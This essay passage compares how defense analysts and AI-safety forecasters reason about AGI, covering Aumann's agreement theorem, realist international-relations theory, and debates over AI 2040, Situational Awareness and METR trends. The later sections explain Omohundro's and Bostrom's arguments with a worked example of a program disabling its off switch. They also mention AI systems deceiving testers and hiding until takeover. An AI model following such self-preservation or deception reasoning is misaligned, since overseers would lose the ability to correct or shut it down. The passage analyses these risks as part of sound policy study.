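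The proof starts with the smallest set of situations that Ruth and Omar commonly know they are in. Ruth's posterior must be the same throughout that set, whatever she has seen, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Averaging over everything she might have seen therefore gives that number as the probability of the event across the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Omar's posterior. Since they started from the same prior, their posteriors must match.

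Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each may have tossed the coin several times, they learn less from the numbers, because 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They then take longer to agree, but the theorem implies that they will end up with the same number if they keep announcing their revised ones.

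Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally probable worlds, and an event happens in worlds 1 and 4. Ruth can tell only whether she is in the first two worlds or the last two. Omar can tell only whether he is in world 4. If the real world is 1, Ruth gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Omar gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but Omar cannot rule out world 3, where Ruth would not know his. If Omar announces 1/3, both can rule out world 4. If Ruth then still says 1/2, Omar can also rule out world 3, where her probability would have dropped to zero, and he moves to 1/2.

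Defense analysts and forecasters meet neither of the theorem's conditions. Their posteriors are not common knowledge, partly because many analysts, including RAND's scenario writers, don't publish any. Aumann adds that people who exchange probabilities also have to trust each other, which is hard when each side suspects the other of writing for effect. Surveys and private meetings could fix much of this.

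The missing common prior is the more serious problem. After *AI 2040* appeared, the journalist Timothy B. Lee described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, do not. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Lee says people hold these views so intuitively that each side can hardly believe the other is serious. That sounds like a difference in priors. So does the result of a forecasting tournament described in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, in which AI experts and superforecasters barely converged on the risk after long debate.

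Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any difference in their priors must come from an earlier difference in information. Aumann was less sure, because people who respect each other do disagree about probabilities, although they may suspect each other of bias. Even if Harsanyi was right, the relevant information would include a person's whole education and career, which is too much to convey in a briefing.

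A shared prior would not guarantee agreement either. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof. One is that the shared prior is common knowledge between the two people. Another is that it is common knowledge that both update on it correctly. An admiral and an AI researcher who have just met are unlikely to know either of these things.

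### The assumption that the other side lacks information

People in both groups often explain disagreement by saying that the other side doesn't know enough. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that forecasts of very fast economic growth seem fantastical to people because they imagine only more copies of today's AI, better integrated into business. A reader commenting on a newsletter from Forethought, a research group, wrote that anyone who thinks a US–Chinese agreement of the kind in *AI 2040* could work must be oblivious to the history of failed international coordination and uneducated about international relations. Each explanation is convenient for the person who gives it, because it implies that the other side should learn what that person already knows.

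*AI 2040* prompted a more careful version of this argument, about the Chinese leadership. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public and put their computing power where each side could destroy the other's. The authors let the American government behave more wisely than they expect it to, but try to have China act as it plausibly would, so much of the scenario depends on why Beijing signs.

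In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects to their answer. He reads the plan's FAQ to mean that the authors think the Chinese Communist Party underrates advanced AI today and will change course when it sees how much is at stake. In his view, they mistake a disagreement about the threat for a lack of information. Beijing could grasp the dangers completely and still choose weaker AI under its own control over a stronger system run by an international consortium. Joining the consortium would mean opening up sensitive research, accepting limits on the military and loosening the Party's grip on power.

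The authors' wording partly supports him. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic who works at an AI company, says that China would accept mainly because the status quo is terrible for it. As AI improves and the United States stays ahead, the reply adds, "we expect them to wake up to this reality." The authors therefore expect Chinese leaders to learn that China is losing, but a government could believe that without sharing the authors' fear of misaligned AI.

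Alexander's reply to Friedman on Astral Codex Ten is the best one, although he helped write some of *AI 2040* and is hardly neutral. He says that China shares several American worries, such as social disruption and a pace of change that nobody controls. China is also behind the United States, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This explanation rests on China's interests and does not require a major change of thinking in Beijing.

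Friedman's essay also answers that. The terms that make the deal attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, likewise argues that China will never agree to permanent second place. He wants the United States to be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. If Friedman and Salib are right, both governments could understand AI equally well and still fail to agree.

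There is some evidence about what people in Beijing already know. China's national "AI+" plan does not mention AGI, but the Chinese academic Gong Ke said at Davos that this does not mean the government fails to understand its importance, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes two prominent Chinese scientists on extinction or "existential risks" from AI, one of them addressing the UN Security Council. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry nevertheless dismissed an American proposal to slow frontier AI as "fearmongering", as Channing Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

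In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The essay did not call for a slowdown, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Its publication shows that the warnings have reached China's elite, which counts against simple ignorance as the explanation. It doesn't show that the top leaders believe the warnings, and a Party journal is written for a particular audience. If missing information were the main obstacle, support for a slowdown should follow as awareness grows. That had not happened by late November, although Trump said after meeting Xi that the two had agreed on unspecified "joint guardrails".

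Similar doubts apply to the plan's critics in the West. In the comments under the response to Krier, one of the plan's authors wrote that the central disagreement is about whether AGI and superintelligence are real, and that almost everything else follows from it. A reader replied that they firmly believe in both, and that this belief is behind some of their doubts about the plan. Another thought that such critics usually accept the same raw capabilities but disagree about what those capabilities could achieve in the world. The author had found the opposite and suggested checking by asking critics when they expect AI to pass a list of specific milestones. Critics who give much later dates than the authors may change their minds about the plan if AI progresses quickly. Those who give similar dates and still reject the plan must disagree about politics or about what such systems could do, and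 faster progress alone probably wouldn't persuade them.

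## What training in international relations leads analysts to expect

People who expect the same AI progress can still disagree about what governments would do with it, and many defense analysts learned how governments behave from courses in international relations. That training could explain how they picture AGI. On this account, security professionals learn realism, which treats states as the main actors and relative power as what is at stake, so they see AGI as a capability that some states have and others lack. Surveys of scholars and officials only partly support this explanation. Realists appear to be a minority in both groups, but putting states at the center is also common among non-realists.

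### What realists ask about AGI

Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean only that no authority stands above states. Kenneth Waltz built his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on this idea. Since a state under attack can't count on rescue, each has to look after itself. Waltz thought that this pressure and the distribution of power shape international politics more than any country's form of government does. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop AGI development at some level of capability, a realist would ask who could enforce the agreement.

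States under anarchy also worry about relative gains. Suppose two countries each have an economy of size 100, and sharing AI research would raise one to 120 and the other to 140. Both would be richer, but the first country's economy would be only 86 percent as large as its rival's, and its government might refuse the deal if it feared the rival's future army. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argued that great powers look for chances to become dominant because states can never be certain of each other's intentions. Waltz expected more caution, because a state that grows too strong tends to drive others to combine against it. Both theories lead an analyst to ask who would gain more from AGI, and whether the gain would be large enough to put one state beyond challenge.

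Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that want only safety can end up in an arms race. One state arms to protect itself, another cannot be sure why and arms too, and both become less safe. How bad this gets depends on whether attack is easier than defense (the offense-defense balance) and whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

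| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones** | Most dangerous: every state has reason to arm and to strike early | The dilemma remains, but states can protect themselves without threatening others much |
| **States can tell them apart** | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states get some warning | Safest: states can arm for defense without alarming anyone |

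AGI is hard to place in this table. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two contributors to the Perry World House collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could verify a limit only by seeing a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. Making them recognizable would move AI from the top row to the bottom row, even if nobody limited what AI can do.

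The offense-defense balance probably varies by type of warfare. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon guesses that AGI would favor defenders on land, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. RAND's scenario "The New '90s" assumes that AGI would favor attackers in software.

### AGI as a military advantage

Scholars can apply these ideas to AGI without deciding whether it is coming. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, claims no expertise on how soon AGI might arrive and considers only what it would do for the armed forces of the country that built it. AGI could make better decisions and make them faster, but Weisiger doubts that either ability would bring easy victories over a competent enemy.

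Better decisions are of limited use against an opponent who is deliberately unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender has troops for only one. If the defender secretly tosses a coin to pick a road, the attacker will run into those troops half the time, however clever the plan. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which could have ended with the German forces encircled if French and British generals had recognized the main attack sooner. An AGI might have found the best available gamble, but the attack could still have failed.

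When one army makes decisions faster, its opponents look for countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and netting. An army fighting at machine speed would also keep losing equipment that factories have to replace. Even a decisive victory may not produce the political result a government wanted, as the United States learned in Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger concludes that the first country with AGI would gain less than people imagine, so rivals should have little reason to go to war to stop another country from getting AGI first.

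The coin-toss argument applies to a game whose moves both sides know. It would not hold if an AGI discovered a new move, such as a third road, and Weisiger accepts that AGI might do best in cyberwarfare, where attackers look for such openings. Weisiger is modest about predicting when AGI will arrive, but assumes that it will work for the country that built it. Weisiger expects the AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, but does not consider whether it might have goals of its own, which is the question that most concerns AI-safety forecasters.

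Fearon also doubts, because of nuclear deterrence, that AGI would transform the balance of power. A country with secure nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares intense conflicts between great powers before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter most. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which states bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome.

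To end this situation, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would require thousands of steps to go right without a realistic rehearsal. The target could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's territory. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, cautions that leaders act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive weapon might still attack. This caution applies to Weisiger's argument as well.

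Fearon makes an exception for an AGI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, and admits he is not sure what anyone could do about it. The AI systems in the race ending of *AI 2027* use a milder version of this method. Deterrence also requires an opponent with something to lose, and a misaligned AI would have no population to protect. Mitre and Predd had earlier listed five hard security problems that AGI could create. Fearon takes positions on four of them, but writes "I do not have considered views" about the other, AI systems that threaten security as agents in their own right.

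### Whether the danger peaks before AGI

Security scholars also disagree about when competition over AGI would be most dangerous. Sarah Kreps, writing for Perry World House, applies Jervis's argument to the years before AGI, when no government would know how close its rivals were. Similar uncertainty about nuclear forces contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. This uncertainty may be worse with AI, because progress in code, data and private computing clusters is harder to track than the number of missiles. A faster and more open race would therefore shorten the dangerous period. Kreps describes AGI as a system for prediction and planning, explicitly not an artificial person, and hopes it would help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

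Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that the race itself is the danger. Companies that once held models back for months now often give outside testers only days or weeks, and they are not ready to stop a capable state from stealing their technology. Governments will face similar pressure to cut corners as they adopt AI for national security. Brundage expects this to make four kinds of crisis more likely: a "flash war" that automated forces escalate before people can intervene, a preemptive attack on a rival that is pulling ahead, a catastrophic biological or cyber attack, and loss of control.

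Their advice differs partly because they expect AGI at different times. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves plenty of time for misjudgment. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. IST's respondents also expected AGI much sooner than Kreps does, so the long period of uncertainty that she fears now looks less likely. The openness she recommends would also be harder to achieve in a fast race. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't.

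### Lindsay's forecast and the place of judgment

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, does not share Weisiger's reluctance to forecast. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, a demanding standard close to what IST called superintelligence. He also accuses commercial and government interests of exaggerating AGI, but his main argument is about judgment.

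Military officers often describe decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors already help with observing, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data by prediction. According to Lindsay, none of these supplies judgment, which includes the goals, values and sense of what matters that guide the whole loop. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who said in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". A machine has no stake in the outcome of a war, unlike people who are resolved to kill and die for something. Lindsay concludes that automation will make armies more dependent on human judgment.

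This is a good argument against letting a machine decide which wars are worth fighting. It is weaker as a forecast, because a system without human commitments could still plan, persuade and do research better than any person. It could also pursue a goal consistently without caring about it in Haugeland's sense. AI-safety forecasters worry about roughly this kind of system, one that is very capable but indifferent to what people value. Governments might still let it make such decisions, especially if they thought a rival was doing so.

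Lindsay accepts that machines will beat people at many specific tasks, as they do at chess and Go. The range of those tasks has since grown greatly. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and that OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026. AI also does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. Lindsay could call each of these another specific task, but today's leading models, unlike a chess program, can write software, solve mathematical problems and run long projects. Although they have not shown that they can command an army, they have made a probability near zero through 2041 very hard to defend.

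Training in international security therefore doesn't determine when people expect AGI. Weisiger leaves the question to others, Kreps and Lindsay expect AGI to take a long time or never arrive, and Henry Kissinger ended his career writing about AI as the source of an existential security dilemma. Their training more clearly influences what they ask once they suppose AGI exists.

### How many scholars and officials are realists

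If realism explained the defense analysts' picture of AGI, many of their teachers would probably be realists. The *TRIP 2017 U.S. Faculty Survey Report*, from the Teaching, Research, and International Policy Project at William & Mary, found that 19 percent of American international-relations faculty called their approach realist. About as many were constructivists, who emphasize how ideas and norms shape what states want. Another 15 percent were liberals, who give more weight to institutions, trade and domestic politics, and a third did not use any such school. When asked which scholars had most influenced the field over the previous 20 years, faculty named the constructivist Alexander Wendt most often, followed by Robert Keohane, who is known for his work on institutions. Mearsheimer came third, Fearon fourth and Waltz fifth.

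In *Future of the International Order Survey (FIOS)*, Milner, Peterson and colleagues (2020) found even fewer realists, 14 percent, among scholars in the United States and 16 other countries. But 77 percent of respondents agreed that states remain the primary actors in world politics. Many of those scholars reject other parts of realism. Of all respondents, 85 percent thought that international institutions change anarchy in important ways, and 62 percent thought that domestic politics often best explains relations among states. *The Myth of the Eclectic IR Scholar* (2023), an analysis of a 2020 survey of nearly two thousand scholars, found that people who claimed no school had beliefs structured much like everyone else's, and that scholars' beliefs, rather than their labels, correlated with their predictions. Counting self-described realists therefore understates how many scholars think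 first about states.

Security specialists made up only about a fifth of the 2020 respondents, and they may be more realist than their colleagues. A survey of officials is a better test. In *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) asked 234 current and former senior American national security officials which academic theories they knew. Those who knew a theory then said whether they were confident in it and whether it influenced their work.

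| Theory | Knew it | Of those, at least somewhat confident in it | Of those, said it influenced their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured destruction | 99% | 86% | 56% |
| Clash of civilizations | 90% | 37% | 32% |
| Waltz's realism | 69% | 52% | 54% |
| Democratic peace (democracies rarely fight each other) | 56% | 63% | 47% |

Only about 36 percent of all the officials both knew Waltz's thesis and had some confidence in it. Of those who knew it, 54 percent had heard about it from colleagues and 47 percent had read his main book. Officials who knew the theories had more confidence in the democratic peace, which liberals favor, than in realism, and mutual assured destruction was much more widely accepted than either. Fearon's essay is therefore closer to what officials believe than a textbook account of anarchy is.

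Their degrees also varied. Forty-five percent had trained mainly in international affairs or political science, 11 percent in history, 9 percent in law and 3 percent in the natural or computational sciences. A historian might look for precedents for AGI, an engineer might ask how a system fails, and a former commander might want to know who can stop it. Defense analysis also has a mathematical side, including the decision theory that RAND contributed in its early years. None of these backgrounds leads automatically to realism. Avey and Desch did not ask about AI, so their survey cannot show how degrees affect views of AGI.

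Officials take much of their general outlook from social science. In the TRIP Project's *2017 TRIP Survey of Policymakers* (2018), 68 percent of those who answered the question said that social science mainly provided the intellectual background for their work. Fifty-six percent rated international affairs very useful to policymakers, compared with 20 percent for the hard sciences. An official with those preferences might read a paper on deterrence before one on how an AI model deceived its testers. However, the sample included trade and development officials, and the survey took place before chatbots made AI research prominent in Washington.

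A later survey gives a similar impression of their priorities. *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) found that 74 percent of officials placed China's rise among the three most important foreign policy issues. AI was not on the list of options, though respondents could choose "other". China's growing power is reason enough for concern, whether or not an official accepts realism. Climate change came second and American political instability third, so these officials were not thinking only about rival states.

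Liberals and constructivists would dispute the realist view of an AGI race. A liberal might ask which companies and voters want a race, and whether an inspection body could make an agreement credible. A constructivist might point to the nuclear taboo, the idea that a moral norm has helped prevent nuclear war, and ask whether people could build a similar norm against some uses of AI. These differences matter for whether an agreement could work. But in all these accounts people still make the decisions, through governments, firms or shared norms, and AI is the thing they decide about. Liberals and constructivists therefore share the realist assumption that AGI is something people hold, and teaching analysts more of either theory would not necessarily remove it.

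### *Situational Awareness* and its critics

The best-known argument for treating AGI as a prize in a contest between states came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and lead quickly to superintelligence, and that whichever of the United States and China got there first would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. He therefore wanted America to lead and to protect its AI secrets much better, a position he called "AGI realism".

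Aschenbrenner also had a safety researcher's reason for wanting a lead. He argued that a lead of a year or two would let the United States spend an extra six months on alignment at the most dangerous stage, while a lead of only a month or two would be too short to allow a pause. He took loss of control seriously but thought the problem could be solved, and he hoped American power would provide the time to solve it.

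Critics trained in international relations objected that Aschenbrenner had adopted realists' fear of rivals but not their warnings about dominance. If Beijing believed that an American lead would become permanent, Waltz's theory would predict resistance, perhaps including sabotage or an attack while China still had the chance. Mearsheimer's version gives Aschenbrenner more support because it predicts that great powers will seek dominance. But it also predicts that China will resist American dominance, so a lead would be unlikely to give the United States a quiet year for alignment research.

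Some critics went further and rejected the realist framing. They drew on securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security threat partly because influential people persuade others to treat it as one. Secrecy and racing look reasonable if leaders call AGI a threat to the nation, while restraint looks more reasonable if they call it a threat to humanity. On this view, *Situational Awareness* made the race it described more likely. This is a fair warning about the influence of such essays, but changing the language would not solve the enforcement problem, because two governments could agree that AGI threatens everyone and still suspect each other of building it.

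Fearon cites Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as an example of comparing AGI with the nuclear revolution, but disputes its premise that AGI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If AGI cannot remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, getting it first does not bring the sudden dominance that would justify a panicked race. Aschenbrenner's conclusions come mostly from his belief in a decisive advantage, which does not require training in international relations. Fearon has that training and rejects the belief. Together, the two cases are some evidence against the idea that training in realism produces the realist picture of AGI.

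Others objected to the timetable. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that leaders who think a decisive contest is three years away can justify almost anything, and recalled that fear of one country after another falling to communism helped draw the United States into Vietnam. Another decade would leave time for alignment research and for building trust between governments. Kannegieter argued that AGI would take longer because language models could not reason about problems unlike those in their training data. In July 2024, the best AI score on a set of abstract puzzles was 43 percent, while humans averaged 84.

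That technical objection is now out of date. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer on 49. Aschenbrenner's date may still be somewhat early, but it no longer looks far-fetched. More leaders now have reason to believe time is short, so Kannegieter's warning about what leaders do when they believe this has become more relevant.

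### What a state-centered view catches and misses

Analysts trained in international relations are good at seeing what can keep an invention from changing the global balance of power. An AGI might design a superb drone swarm, but as Fearon points out, people who disagree about costs and priorities would still have to make thousands of decisions before an army could use it. These analysts also ask why a government would sign an agreement that leaves it weaker. Friedman and Salib raised this question about *AI 2040*, and forecasters who want such an agreement need to answer it.

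Relative power is a poor measure of a danger that everyone shares. If the United States and China each lost half their strength to machines they could not control, the balance between them would not change. RAND included such a case in "The AGI Coup", but an analyst who mainly wants to know which country ends up stronger may give it little thought.

A realist could reasonably reply that states want power largely because they want to survive, and that neither Waltz nor Mearsheimer expected them to sacrifice their survival for a lead over rivals. No ruler wants to create a rival, so a government that understood the risk would have a selfish reason to keep its own AI under control, whether or not it trusted anyone else. Realism could even apply to the AI itself. A coalition of machines with its own weapons and the ability to refuse orders would be another power under anarchy, and human governments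 would have reason to unite against it.

This reply works best if the AI reveals itself, which the systems in *AI 2027* avoid doing until it is too late. Realists usually treat a state as a single actor that knows its own interests. That assumption is a poor guide when the state's leaders rely on a machine to identify those interests. Intelligence officers have more experience with deception from inside a government. Lindsay's latest book is about secret statecraft, so his field may have more to offer on this problem than his forecast suggests.

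## What training in machine learning and decision theory leads forecasters to expect

AI-safety forecasters draw on machine learning and decision theory, which many of them learned outside a university department. Kokotajlo studied philosophy, for example, and Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist. The two fields influence their forecasts differently, though people often treat them as one. Machine learning, the field that produced today's AI systems, encourages forecasters to extend measured trends and expect new abilities early, so it mostly affects when they expect AGI. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, encourages them to treat a capable system as an agent pursuing goals, which mostly affects what they fear from it.

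### Extending measured trends

The forecasters' favorite trend comes from METR. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each one takes. They then give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon means the model has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

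Horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by its doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196.5 days for the period since 2019 and 130.8 days for models since 2023. At the start of 2026, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The slower rate would bring that to about 18 hours by the end of the year, and the faster one to about 35.

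In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, guessed a horizon of 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that the next version of the model had a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra calls her January forecast much too conservative and guesses that the true horizon will pass 100 hours by December. METR could not easily check this, because it had too few long tasks. The 12-hour estimate already had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

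Someone who has had this experience a few times learns to distrust claims about what AI cannot do, but the lesson can also mislead. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By November, though, the speedup in AI research that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

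Extrapolation also requires more judgment than the graphs show. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though neither figure came from a measurement. By August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said the method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does.

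A deeper problem is that a trend gives little indication of when it will end. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because its data show no slowdown and the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. Tiny differences in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a sensible reason not to estimate one, but it isn't evidence that progress has no ceiling.

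Any ceiling or slowdown in AI progress may come in work that is hard to grade. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in mathematics and coding than in choosing a research direction. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff found none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, which gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects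 of an employee.

### Treating a capable system as an agent

The idea that a more capable system will resist its owners comes from decision theory, not from METR's graph. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave it an influential form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain drives, including self-protection. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it can't play any more chess, so it has a reason to stop them.

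Suppose a program always chooses the action that maximizes the number of chess games it can expect to play, and it has time for 1,000. There is a 10 percent chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts. If it does nothing, it can expect to play 900 games. If it first spends the time of 20 games disabling the switch, it can expect to play 980, so it disables the switch. The calculation doesn't depend on chess, so a program that computes digits of pi or looks for cancer drugs could reach the same result.

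The conclusion can fail if the numbers change. If the chance of a shutdown is only 1 percent, leaving the switch alone is worth 990 games, more than the 980 from disabling it. If the designers make the program count tampering as a loss of 100 games, disabling the switch is worth only 880. Omohundro claims that designers have to do something like this deliberately, and that a clever system will treat crude barriers as problems to solve.

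To explain why an AI would calculate like this, Omohundro relies on the expected-utility theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. The theorem shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as if it gave each outcome a value and picked the option with the highest average value. An agent that breaks the rules can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep buying tickets from one city to the next forever. Omohundro expects that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies.

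In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list of these aims includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

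An agent with a modest goal might still use a large amount of resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it could keep using resources to check. It would stop if checking had a downside that it cared about.

Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro about consistency. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever swindler loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, so it may not bother to fix them. He also notes that an agent facing rivals of similar power may find it pointless to grab resources. Later papers have questioned the theory's foundations. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges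 to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines several possible weaknesses, including that human motivation is too messy to divide neatly into final and instrumental goals. This matters for current AI too, because developers train models on examples and rewards rather than writing a list of goals into them.

The idea of an intelligence explosion connects the trends to the arguments about agents. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces it to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to improve themselves would find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. *AI 2027* combines this idea with Omohundro's drives, but a person can accept one without the other. Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments before the trends METR measures existed, and those arguments do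 not depend on a date. Aschenbrenner accepted the trends but worried mainly about which country would lead.

### Rare disasters and long arguments

Decision theory also affects how people treat small probabilities. Most of IST's respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. A half-percent chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 40 million lives, while a 20 percent chance of a war that kills a million people is an expected loss of 200,000. Someone who compares risks by expected loss could agree with the respondents' estimate and still consider extinction the bigger problem.

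Expected-loss calculations are weak for rare disasters because nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.5 percent from one of 0.005 percent, and the expected loss differs a hundredfold between them. The leading AI-safety forecasters do not depend on such small probabilities, because they think catastrophe is fairly likely. Defense planners constantly prepare for a nuclear war they consider improbable. The two groups therefore differ less in how they reason about rare disasters than in how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

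One reason for low estimates is that the argument for an AI takeover has many steps. It might have five: companies build AI that outperforms people at most work, the AI pursues long-term goals, those goals conflict with what people want, developers fail to correct this, and the AI can take control. A reader who finds each step 80 percent likely might multiply the five probabilities and get about 33 percent. At 60 percent per step, the result is about 8 percent.

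Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the careless version of this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with a 50 percent chance each. By the time Trump had passed four of them, the same logic implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. Yudkowsky explains that each probability has to assume all the earlier stages have happened, and people rarely adjust enough for this. They also tend to avoid extreme numbers, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely.

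The effect of correlated steps can be large. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy to control. All five steps are certain if it is hard, and each independently has a 60 percent chance if it is easy. Any one step then has an 80 percent chance, but the probability of all five is 54 percent, compared with 33 percent if the steps were unrelated. Each step that goes badly is evidence that control is hard, so after four such steps the fifth has a 95 percent chance.

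People might also lose control in more than one way. An AI might deceive them, or they might gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. If each route had a 33 percent chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 55 percent.

But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a long list of routes can mislead just as a long list of steps can. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent routes a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works comes to 65 percent, even if the honest figure for each is closer to 1 percent. Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether doctors could ever revive frozen bodies as an example of what not to do with steps. Kaufman replied that he had estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and had left out other routes because one was much likelier than the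 rest. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the step-by-step method, which skeptical forecasters still use, a fallacy.

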